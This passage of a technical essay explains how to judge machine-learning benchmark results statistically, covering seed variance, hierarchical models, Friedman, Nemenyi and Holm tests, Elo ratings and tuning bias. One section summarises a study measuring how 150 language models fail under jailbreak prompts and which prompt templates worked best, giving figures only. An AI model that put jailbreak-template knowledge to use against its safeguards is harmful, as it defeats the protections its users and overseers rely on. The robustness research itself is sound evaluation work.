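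The number of runs needed also depends on the benchmark. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies language models that train on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary text. Across three pretraining seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on a set of ordinary tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Three seeds were enough to show a consistent gain on the ordinary tasks, but not to show whether the training raises or lowers grammar scores.

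### 150 models from 25 data recipes

In a larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They started from 25 data recipes, each a particular selection of text for pretraining. Each recipe had three base models of about a billion parameters that differed only in the pretraining seed. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

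Each model answered 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training, 20 times each, and a classifier judged whether each response was a refusal. Chang and colleagues then divided the variance in the models' overall non-refusal rates among three sources:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
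| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, and the shares depend on which classifier is the judge. With a different classifier, the base model accounted for 49% of the variation and the data recipe for 23%. Chang and colleagues therefore don't claim to know which source is largest for harmful prompts. But with either classifier, a substantial share of the variation came from pretraining runs that differed only in the seed.

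Estimating a recipe's average non-refusal rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation between recipes (3.5 points). Comparing two recipes using one model each gave the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error fell to 1.99 points (3.44/√3).

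Three post-training runs of one base model would take much less compute, but they would also reduce the standard error much less. Within a recipe, the shares in the table imply a correlation of 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63, between models that come from the same base model. The three runs therefore count as only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.63), or 1.3, independent models, and the standard error would fall only to about 3.0 points. Even with unlimited post-training runs, it would still be 2.7 points.

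Pretraining mattered even more for which prompts worked. Some prompts combined a request with one of 91 templates, and Chang and colleagues checked whether pairs of models shared the same most effective template. They did in 67% of pairs that differed only in the post-training seed (interval 55% to 79%), but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs of the same recipe (19% to 35%).

Each template's score came from only 5 to 24 prompts, so small leads could easily reverse by chance. But new pretraining runs also reversed large leads much more often than new post-training seeds did. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time with a new post-training seed and 25.3% of the time with a new pretraining run. For leads above 20 points, the rates were 0.05% and 8.9%. Repeating only the post-training would have made the ranking of templates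 look far more reliable than it was.

The data recipe helped determine how often a model failed but had little influence on which prompts it failed on. Those differences came mostly from the individual pretraining run. After a correction for sampling noise, the non-refusal rates of two models from the same run had an average correlation across prompts of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs of the same recipe and 0.779 for models from different recipes.

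Reusing the seed did not reproduce the run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more on their own hardware, using its original seed. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Small numerical differences during training were apparently enough to make the runs diverge. Each completed pretraining run therefore counts as a separate repetition, even if it shares a seed with another.

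### Rankings that reverse between settings

More runs in one setting make the result for that setting more precise, but the result may differ in other settings. Li (2026) compared five fine-tuning methods in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using OXRL, a software framework that keeps everything except the method as similar as possible. The test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so it measured reasoning, not robustness. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on correct solutions, and the other four methods train it on judgments of which answers are better.

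| Method | Accuracy with 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO ranked last at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. Li calls this a complete reversal, which is nearly right. Nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order, and the exception was IPO, which stayed ahead of KTO.

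The repeated runs of each method in this study were at first duplicates. The component that ordered the training data used its own default seed because Li's software never passed it the seed for the run, so runs with supposedly different seeds made the same updates. With 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After Li corrected the fault and retrained the models, DPO averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

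Li repeated all five methods with three working seeds at 1.5 billion parameters and ran one or two seeds per method at 3 billion. The methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. Li did not retrain the 7-billion-parameter models, so each of their scores comes from a single run. The results table still gives some of these scores a standard deviation of 0.0, and a standard deviation of exactly zero across training runs is a reason to check for an error.

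Single runs are still enough to show that SimPO overtook SFT. It went from 15.7 points behind to 9.4 points ahead, while the largest standard deviation Li measured after the correction was about 2 points. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is much less certain.

SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters came mostly from the format of the answers. GSM8K's strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required form. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher, putting them at about 80.9% and 80.3%. SimPO's large disadvantage in small models disappeared at 7 billion parameters, but whether it became an advantage depends on the scoring rule.

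A change in rank can be due to chance rather than a real reversal. On MATH, a harder test, SimPO rose from last to second among five methods used to train models with 1.5 billion parameters. But all five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a range smaller than the standard error of each score (about 0.6 points with 5,000 problems), so their order doesn't mean much.

The amount of training data can also reverse a ranking. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied methods that predict a range of possible outcomes instead of a single value. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network and combines the resulting predictions, while a deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks. For each amount of data, Zhan and colleagues drew 50 random training sets and used the results to calculate the probability that dropout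 is better on average:

| Training examples | Energy | Yacht | Concrete | Synthetic | Kin8nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | – | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Energy data, dropout was almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. Fifty repetitions were enough to establish the result for 50 examples, but no number of repetitions at that size would have revealed the reversal at 200. The reversal doesn't follow a general rule about small samples either, since the ensemble did better on the Yacht data with 50 examples.

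Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found that some rankings of language models reversed when the same questions were asked with two solved examples instead of none. They compared finished models, not training methods, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. For each condition, they averaged results over 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers. They counted a reversal only if there was clear evidence for a different winner in each condition, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

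The ranking reversed between conditions in 16 of 270 pairs. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two conditions puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Analyzing such averages gave a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs.

The 16 reversals are far from independent, since 15 of them involve Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy, this model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the two examples appeared in the same message as the question, but most of the loss disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. One model's sensitivity to formatting may therefore explain nearly all of the reversals.

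Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to average. If a condition is part of the reported result, as in "accuracy with two examples", researchers should report each version of it separately. If the versions are interchangeable and the result doesn't mention them, as with the exact wording of an instruction, researchers should average over them. They should decide before seeing the scores. By this rule, a robustness study could average over seeds but should report each type of attack separately if its conclusions mention the attack.

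### A model that separates general and local advantages

A hierarchical model can estimate how much of a method's lead is general and how much belongs to particular settings. In its simplest form, it divides each score into five parts:

score = overall average + method + setting + method-by-setting interaction + run.

The method term is a method's general advantage or disadvantage, and the setting term represents how easy the setting is for every method. The interaction is the additional advantage or disadvantage of one method in one setting, and the run term is the luck of a single training run. Subtracting B's score from A's in the same setting cancels the overall average and the setting term, which leaves

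margin = general advantage + local advantage + luck.

Repeated runs in each setting can distinguish a method's advantage in that setting from luck, because the advantage stays the same across runs while luck varies.

Consider two invented benchmarks, each with four settings. The run-to-run standard deviation is 0.6 points, and each method has five separate runs per setting.

| Setting | Even benchmark: A minus B | Uneven benchmark: A minus B |
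|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +3.9 |
| 2 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Average | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Luck alone gives each margin a variance of 0.6² × 2/5, or 0.144. If A had the same true advantage in every setting, the four margins should vary by about this much. On the even benchmark their variance is 0.133, so luck can explain the differences between settings, and the estimated variance of A's true advantage is zero. On the uneven benchmark the variance of the margins is 3.83. Subtracting 0.144 leaves 3.69, so A's true advantage varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

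An analysis that ignored the interaction would treat the two benchmarks alike. It would give the average margin a standard error of √(0.144/4), or 0.19 points, so A's lead would be 5.3 standard errors in both cases. This is correct as a statement about the four settings tested. For a claim about settings of this kind in general, the standard error must include the variation between settings:

| | Even benchmark | Uneven benchmark |
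|---|---|---|
| Variance of the four margins | 0.133 | 3.83 |
| Variance expected from luck | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Estimated variance of local advantages | 0 | 3.69 |
| Standard error of the general advantage | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| p-value (t-test, four settings) | 0.012 | 0.38 |

The even benchmark is evidence that A has a general advantage. The uneven one is evidence that A has an advantage in setting 1, where the margin is about ten times its standard error, but it gives little reason to expect A to win in a new setting.

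More runs would not change this. With 100 runs per method in each setting, the standard error of the general advantage on the uneven benchmark would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. With 16 settings and the original five runs, it would fall to 0.49 if the new settings varied as much as the first four.

The model also pulls each setting's estimate toward the average, more strongly when luck explains more of the variation. On the even benchmark, all four estimates become 1.0 because nothing suggests that the differences between them are real. On the uneven benchmark, 96% of the variance comes from local advantages, so the estimate for setting 1 falls only from 3.9 to 3.8.

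Four settings give only a rough estimate of how much an advantage varies between settings, just as four runs do for run-to-run variation. On the even benchmark, the estimated standard deviation of the local advantages is zero, but its 95% interval extends to about 1.3 points, so A could still be worse than B in some untested settings.

Researchers must also decide which terms to treat as random. *DECoVaC* (2019), a proposal for designing machine-learning experiments, distinguishes fixed effects, which are constant differences that the researcher wants to measure, from random effects, which vary across a population. Treating settings as random lets researchers draw conclusions about new settings, but only if the tested ones are reasonably typical of them, and four data sets chosen because they were easy to download may not be.

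Published versions of the model differ mainly in how they handle the interaction. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of methods that predict the time until an event such as death, gives each data set its own random level of difficulty and lets each method's performance depend on measured properties of the data, such as the number of records. This can show why a method has an advantage only on some data sets, but it misses causes that nobody measured.

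*DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, instead includes a random interaction between model and language, which accounts for 7% to 9% of the variance in scores. A given model scores about five points higher or lower in a given language than its general ability and the language's measured features would predict.

Results can also vary much more between runs on some data sets than on others. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classification methods, points out that reducing each data set to one average margin discards its standard deviation. A hierarchical model can keep it and give noisy data sets less weight. Zhan and colleagues also let the noise differ between methods, and add a term for each training set because all the methods learned from the same 50 samples. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), which compares ways of combining different types of data,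 uses a hierarchical model to estimate the probability that a method will win on a new data set.

The terms must also reflect which scores share a source. In the two invented benchmarks, every setting had its own training runs, so luck in one setting did not affect another. In ImageNet-C, all 75 scores of a network come from the same run, so they need a shared run term. If each score has its own run term, one lucky network counts as 75 separate successes, and the model's estimate of the general advantage appears far more certain than it should. Settings that share a base model or a data set need shared interaction terms for the same reason. For example, ten settings built from two base models provide only two independent observations of whether the advantage depends on the base model.

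## How is a ranking of many methods tested?

Nine methods form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 0.05 level, about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 pairs would differ significantly by chance. Demšar criticizes papers that run all 21 t-tests between seven algorithms and list the significant differences, because some of those differences are likely to be false. Researchers can instead test first whether the methods differ at all, then compare pairs with a stricter threshold.

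### Nine methods under three seeds

MMDG-Bench is a good example because Dong and colleagues ranked its nine methods separately for each seed. The models learn from several kinds of input at once, such as video and sound, and are then tested under conditions missing from their training data. Six data sets cover three tasks: recognizing actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging a speaker's sentiment. For each method and data set, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, chose among them using only data from the training conditions, and ran the chosen configuration with three seeds. In total, they trained 7,402 networks for 95 combinations of training and test conditions.

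They published the rankings for one data set, HAC, in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform seven actions such as sleeping and swimming. A network learns from two of these groups and is tested on the third. Each method's score is its average accuracy over the three possible tests:

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMMDG | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 70.81 ± 1.13 |
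| MOOSA | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 70.95 ± 1.26 |
| MBCD | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 70.17 ± 0.95 |
| JAT | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 | 69.75 ± 0.87 |
| CMRF | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.67 | 69.35 ± 1.54 |
| ERM | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.00 | 68.93 ± 1.59 |
| GMP | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.67 | 68.72 ± 2.13 |
| RNA-Net | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.67 | 68.75 ± 1.71 |
| NEL | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 67.94 ± 1.80 |

ERM is ordinary training, and the other eight methods add something to it. SimMMDG, for instance, separates the features video and sound share from those specific to each.

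### The Friedman test

The Friedman test extends the sign test to more than two methods. Its null hypothesis is that all k methods are equally good, so that every order is equally likely in each of the N rankings. Each method's average rank should then be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 5 for nine methods. The test measures how far the average ranks Rⱼ are from that value:

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × Σ(Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)².

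SimMMDG's average rank is 3.67 below 5, and NEL's is 4.00 above it. The squares of all nine differences from 5 add up to 54.4. Multiplying this sum by 12 × 3/(9 × 10) = 0.4 gives χ² = 21.8. If the methods were equal and there were enough rankings, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 8 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.005.

In 1980 Ronald Iman and James Davenport showed that this p-value tends to be too high, and proposed a corrected statistic:

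F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²).

Here F = 2 × 21.8/(24 − 21.8) = 19.6, which gives p = 0.0000007 under an F distribution with 8 and 16 degrees of freedom.

Kendall's W describes how well the rankings agree, on a scale from 0 (all average ranks are the same) to 1 (every ranking is identical). It is the Friedman statistic divided by its largest possible value:

W = χ²/(N(k − 1)) = 21.8/24 = 0.91.

The three seeds therefore produced very similar orders. W measures only how closely rankings agree, and a low value can still be statistically significant if there are many rankings. When Demšar compared four versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 data sets, the Friedman statistic was 9.28, so W was only 9.28/42 = 0.22. The corrected statistic, 3.69, was still above the critical value of 2.85.

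### Why three rankings strain the approximation

For the MMDG-Bench ranks, the p-values with and without the correction differ by a factor of more than 7,000. Both are approximations. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use the chi-squared version with more than ten rankings and more than five methods, and with only three rankings it can be far off. If all three seeds had produced the same order, χ² would be 24 and the approximate p-value 0.002. The true probability of this is 1/(9!)², or about 1 in 130 billion, because the second and third rankings would each have to match the first by chance.

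A permutation test avoids the approximation. The researcher shuffles the nine ranks at random within each seed, recalculates χ², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which χ² is at least 21.8. The roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ possible arrangements are too many to list, but a large random sample is enough.

All three runs of a method also share one hyperparameter search. The high agreement is therefore evidence that these nine configurations would rank in a similar order if retrained on HAC, but a new search might change the order.

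### Which methods differ?

A significant Friedman test shows only that the methods are not all equal. To find out which ones differ, researchers often use the Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

CD = q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two average ranks if all methods are equal. The multiplier q grows with the number of methods, from 1.96 for two to 3.102 for nine, to keep the chance of finding any difference among equal methods near 5%. With nine methods and three seeds, CD = 3.102 × √(90/18) = 6.94.

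Only two of the 36 pairs are that far apart. SimMMDG is 7.67 ranks ahead of NEL, and MOOSA is 7.33 ahead. SimMMDG leads ERM by 4.67 ranks and MOOSA leads it by 4.33, so the test doesn't separate either from ordinary training. Seven seeds with the same average ranks would have been enough to separate SimMMDG from ERM.

The Nemenyi test corrects for all 36 comparisons, even if the researcher only wants to know which methods beat the baseline. That question involves only eight comparisons, and Holm's procedure is more powerful for it. The researcher calculates a p-value for each comparison and sorts them from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold, and that comparison and all remaining ones are treated as not significant.

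Demšar's four versions of C4.5 show the difference. The original version had an average rank of 3.14, and the best tuned version had 1.96. The gap of 1.18 is smaller than the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.25, so no pair differs significantly. But three comparisons with the original version give these results:

| Version compared with the original | p | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
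| Both parameters tuned | 0.016 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Leaf size tuned | 0.019 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Confidence setting tuned | 0.607 | 0.050 | No |

This gain in power is legitimate only if the researcher decided to compare everything with the original version before seeing the results.

Under Holm's procedure, no method in MMDG-Bench differs significantly from ERM. The smallest p-value is SimMMDG's, at 0.037, and it would have to be below 0.05/8 = 0.006.

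These p-values use a normal approximation, but *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for calculating them exactly by counting every possible way for two methods to differ. In one seed, two of nine methods can have 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of ranks, so three seeds allow 72³ = 373,248 combinations. The rank sums of SimMMDG and NEL, 4 and 27, differ by 23. Only 14 combinations produce a difference of 23 or more in either direction, so the exact p-value is 14/373,248, or 0.00004, compared with 0.0006 from the normal approximation. For SimMMDG and ERM, the exact and approximate p-values are much closer, at 0.041 and 0.037. With exact p-values and Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, the same two comparisons are significant as in the Nemenyi test.

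### The margins behind the ranks

MOOSA has the highest average accuracy, 70.95%, although SimMMDG ranked first with two of the three seeds. ERM is sixth with 68.93%, 2.02 points below MOOSA. Dong and colleagues point out that the top three methods differ by less than one standard deviation and that MOOSA's lead over ERM is about as large as the standard deviations. They conclude that the ranking is stable at the top and bottom but noisy in the middle. SimMMDG and MOOSA always take the top two places and NEL is always last, but CMRF moves between third and sixth and GMP between fifth and eighth.

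With the published standard deviations, the difference between MOOSA and ERM has a standard error of √((1.26² + 1.59²)/3) = 1.17 points, and a t-test gives p = 0.16. But those standard deviations are probably too large, because they seem to be averages of the standard deviations in the three HAC tests. ERM's are 1.78, 1.71 and 1.29, which average 1.59, the figure printed beside its overall accuracy. The figures for MOOSA and three other methods also match such an average to within 0.01.

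An average of three scores varies less than the individual scores do, unless random variation raises or lowers all three together. That is unlikely here, because each test uses a separately trained network. If the three tests vary independently, the standard deviation of the overall accuracy is about 0.93 points for ERM and 0.76 for MOOSA, and the p-value falls to about 0.04. This may also help to explain why the ranks are so much steadier than the "±" column suggests. The accuracies for each seed would show whether the tests do vary independently.

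Even if the two-point lead is real, other choices affect accuracy more on this data set. Training ERM on two groups instead of one raised its accuracy by 7.39 points. The largest version of CLIP, a general model of images and text, scored 91.08% without training on HAC.

### The same methods in other settings

MMDG-Bench also includes other tasks and base models. The table shows how five methods rank among all nine by average accuracy on all three tasks. The results for the two action data sets use video and sound.

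| Method | Kitchen actions | HAC | Motor faults | Sentiment | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| MBCD | 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5.25 |
| GMP | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5.75 |
| ERM | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.75 |
| NEL | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7.75 |

Kendall's W for all nine methods falls from 0.91 across seeds to 0.55 across these settings, so the order on HAC is repeatable but only partly carries over to other settings. The order also changes with the measure of robustness. When Dong and colleagues blurred the video, SimMMDG fell from second place on HAC to seventh.

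MOOSA is the exception, since it does well in all four settings. It beat ERM in each, by 0.97 to 8.33 points. The Nemenyi test shows no significant difference between the two, because their average ranks differ by 5.5, less than the critical difference of 6.0. When each method is compared only with ERM, however, MOOSA's exact p-value is 0.003, below Holm's first threshold of 0.006.

A researcher who had planned that comparison could report that MOOSA is significantly better than ordinary training. But the advantage disappeared when Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional base networks with transformers, a newer type of network, and retested five methods on the two action data sets:

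| Method | Kitchen actions (%) | HAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MBCD | 56.70 | 73.46 |
| JAT | 56.05 | 76.23 |
| ERM | 56.01 | 74.73 |
| SimMMDG | 55.84 | 74.87 |
| MOOSA | 54.94 | 73.81 |

With transformers, MOOSA trailed ERM by about one point on both data sets. These gaps are too small to show that MOOSA is worse, but it no longer leads. ERM ranked third of five methods on both data sets, and the best method beat it by only 0.69 points on one and 1.50 on the other.

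### Other methods can decide a pairwise result

The p-value of 0.003 for MOOSA and ERM is oddly low for a comparison across four settings, since a sign test on four wins cannot give less than 0.125. The rank test gives a lower value because its result also depends on how many other methods rank between the two. If MOOSA is first and ERM eighth, they are seven ranks apart, but without the six methods between them they would be one rank apart.

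Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that a comparison of two methods should not depend on the others. They describe how this can happen in practice when researchers enter a new method together with several weaker versions of it. Suppose that A is new, B is an established method, and A1, A2 and A3 are weaker versions of A. In 20 settings the results are:

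| Number of settings | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | B, A, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10 | A, A1, A2, A3, B |

A and B each win ten times, so a sign test gives p = 1. But A ranks second whenever it loses, while B ranks fifth, so their average ranks are 1.5 and 3.0. The critical difference for five methods and 20 settings is 2.728 × √(30/120) = 1.36, so A is significantly better under the Nemenyi test. With five weaker versions instead of three, A would be significantly better under this test even if B had won 11 of the 20 settings.

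Including other methods in the test can also hide a real difference between two methods. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods whose true averages differed by 1.5 standard deviations, along with three much better ones. On 20 data sets, a sign test detected the difference 94% of the time and the mean-rank test only 4.6% of the time. The three better methods never ranked between the other two, so they didn't widen the gap in mean ranks, but they multiplied the gap needed for significance by √5.

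The effect also occurs in real data. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classification programs on 54 data sets, including naive Bayes and a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes. When they compared these two versions alongside two of the other five programs, the difference between the versions was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of the other two. A Wilcoxon test on the two versions' own scores gives p = 0.0002 whichever other programs are included.

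They propose comparing each pair of methods with a sign test or Wilcoxon test, using only those two methods' scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs tested. This needs more data than MMDG-Bench's three seeds or four tasks can provide. For one of 36 pairs to pass the strictest threshold, 0.05/36 = 0.0014, a method would need at least 11 wins without a loss. If the methods were compared only with a single baseline, there would be eight pairs, and nine wins without a loss would be enough.

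The correction still depends on which methods are compared. A p-value of 0.004 is significant among four methods, where the strictest threshold is 0.05/6 = 0.008, but may not be among nine. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) also criticizes corrected Wilcoxon tests, because researchers can influence the result by choosing which methods to include. It proposes a table of pairwise results that don't change when methods are added or removed. Such a table is easier to compare across studies, but readers have to keep in mind how many comparisons it contains.

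### Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

Public leaderboards often replace average ranks with ratings. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, use the Elo system from chess to rate models that make predictions from tables of data. TabArena measures ordinary accuracy, not robustness, but robustness leaderboards could use the same method. Each of its 51 data sets counts as a match between every two models, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings R are chosen to fit the results as well as possible, with

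P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Elo rating is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. If each model's strength is πᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400), the expected win rate of model i over model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The first model on the original leaderboard led the second by 17 points, which means an expected win rate of 52%. Erickson and colleagues fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping.

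The table shows five models from that leaderboard, each tuned and combining several configurations. Improvability is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's, averaged over data sets, so lower values are better.

| Model | Elo | Improvability | Data sets on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% | 1 |
| TabM | 1552 | 6.7% | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% | 2 |
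| CatBoost | 1489 | 7.6% | 0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 8.3% | 11 |

LightGBM has a higher Elo rating than CatBoost, but CatBoost is closer to the best model on average. Elo counts only which model won, while improvability uses the size of the errors, so a model that wins more often but loses more heavily can rank higher by Elo and lower by improvability. TabPFNv2 was the best model on 11 data sets, more than any other, yet ranked eleventh by Elo, partly because it could not run on 18 of the 51 data sets and was assigned the default random forest's results on those.

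In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary models to TabArena to test which kinds of model get high ratings. One that finished sixth on every data set had the highest Elo rating, because sixth place among 28 models means beating 22 of 27 opponents. Another, which finished either first or last, stayed outside the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures even when it was first on more than half of the data sets. High ratings therefore go mainly to models that rarely do badly. A user may want that in a default choice, but such a model isn't necessarily the best one for a particular problem.

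Benavoli's objection also applies to Elo ratings. If every pair of methods is compared equally often and there are no ties, a Bradley-Terry model puts the methods in the same order as their average ranks. When the model is fitted to the invented results for A, B and the three weaker versions of A, it rates A about 300 points above B. This implies that A should beat B 85% of the time, although each beat the other in ten settings. The model gives each method a single strength, so it can't represent a method that beats all the others in some settings and loses to all of them in the rest.

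Differences near the top of a leaderboard are often uncertain. When Erickson and colleagues applied the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to their data, the tests could never separate the methods in the leading group, which included both neural networks and tree-based models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the model Seldon ranks fourth of 109 entries on TabArena with 1,904 points, 94 fewer than LimiX-2-1016. With a 94-point gap, LimiX would be expected to win 63% of the time, or on about 32 of the 51 data sets. If that were the actual record, a sign test would give p = 0.09.

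An overall rating can also combine tasks on which methods rank differently. Seldon, for example, ranks fourth overall but third on classification. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, analyzes TabArena's 30 binary classification, 8 multiclass and 13 regression data sets separately instead of pooling them.

### The cost of searching for a winner

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if they include every method the researcher tried. Suppose a team compares 19 variants of a training method with the same baseline, using five seeds for each, and none of the variants is any better or worse than the baseline. Each variant has a probability of 1/2⁵ = 1/32 of beating the baseline with all five seeds, so the expected number that do so is 19/32, or 0.59.

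If each variant had its own five baseline runs, the chance of at least one perfect record would be 1 − (31/32)¹⁹ = 45%. With a shared baseline it is about 29%, because perfect records tend to occur together when the baseline runs happen to score low. The expected number of perfect records is 0.59 in both cases. If a paper presented only the winning variant, readers would see five wins in five and could not know about the other 18 variants.

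The winner's lead would also look convincing. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in the invented example at the start, averages of five runs have a standard deviation of 0.27. The best of 19 equally good variants would then lead the baseline by about 0.5 points on average, which is more than method A's average lead of 0.4.

More seeds make a perfect record harder to get by luck. With nine seeds per variant, the number of perfect records expected by luck falls to 19/512, or 0.04. A team can usually save runs by choosing the best variant from the first five seeds and rerunning only that variant and the baseline with five new seeds. If the variant is no better than the baseline, it has only a 3% chance of winning all five new comparisons, however many others the team tried.

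## Can a consistent winner owe its place to something other than the method?

Rerunning a winner with new seeds averages out random error, but it doesn't remove bias, an error that favors the method in every run. If a team tuned its own method more carefully than the baseline, new runs with the same settings will favor that method just as the old ones did.

### Half a point in every setting

Suppose that methods A and B are equally good, but better tuning adds half a point to A's score in each of 20 settings. Single runs vary by 0.6 points, as in the invented example at the start. The difference between two averages of n runs then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(2/n), and A's win rate follows from the formula Φ(d/s):

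| Runs per score | A's win rate | Expected wins in 20 | Chance of winning all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 14.4 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 91% | 18.1 | 14% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 19.9 | 92% |

With more runs, A's record gets closer to perfect, even though method A is no better than method B. If A wins all 20, the sign test gives p = 0.000002. That p-value is valid because A's models really are better than B's, but it would be a mistake to credit the training method with a difference that came from the tuning.

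A team can give its own method a half-point lead with a little extra tuning. Suppose that a method's scores across hyperparameter configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and that the researcher can tell which configuration is best. On average, the best of 20 random configurations will score 1.31 points above the mean, and the best of five will score 0.81 above it. A team that tries 20 configurations for its own method and five for the baseline therefore has an expected lead of 0.49 points, even if both methods have the same mean score.

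### DomainBed

The best-known example comes from domain generalization, where a model learns from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then perform well on one it wasn't trained on, such as sketches. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods that reportedly did this better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that some of these gains might come from inconsistent tuning, and they built DomainBed, a software framework for training every method under the same conditions.

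The first version compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image data sets and required 45,900 trained networks. The version published in 2021 had thirteen other methods and about 58,000 networks. For each method and each held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter configurations, then repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, initial weights and data splits. They chose among the 20 resulting models in three ways:

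- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples set aside from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation sets aside each training domain in turn and picks the configuration that does best on average on the missing domain.
- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown.

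The table shows accuracies from the 2021 version under the first rule. CORAL, the method with the highest average, trains a network to produce features with similar means and covariances in every domain.

| Data set | What differs between domains | Best earlier result (%) | ERM (%) | CORAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How color relates to the label | – | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
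| VLCS | Photo collection | 75.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
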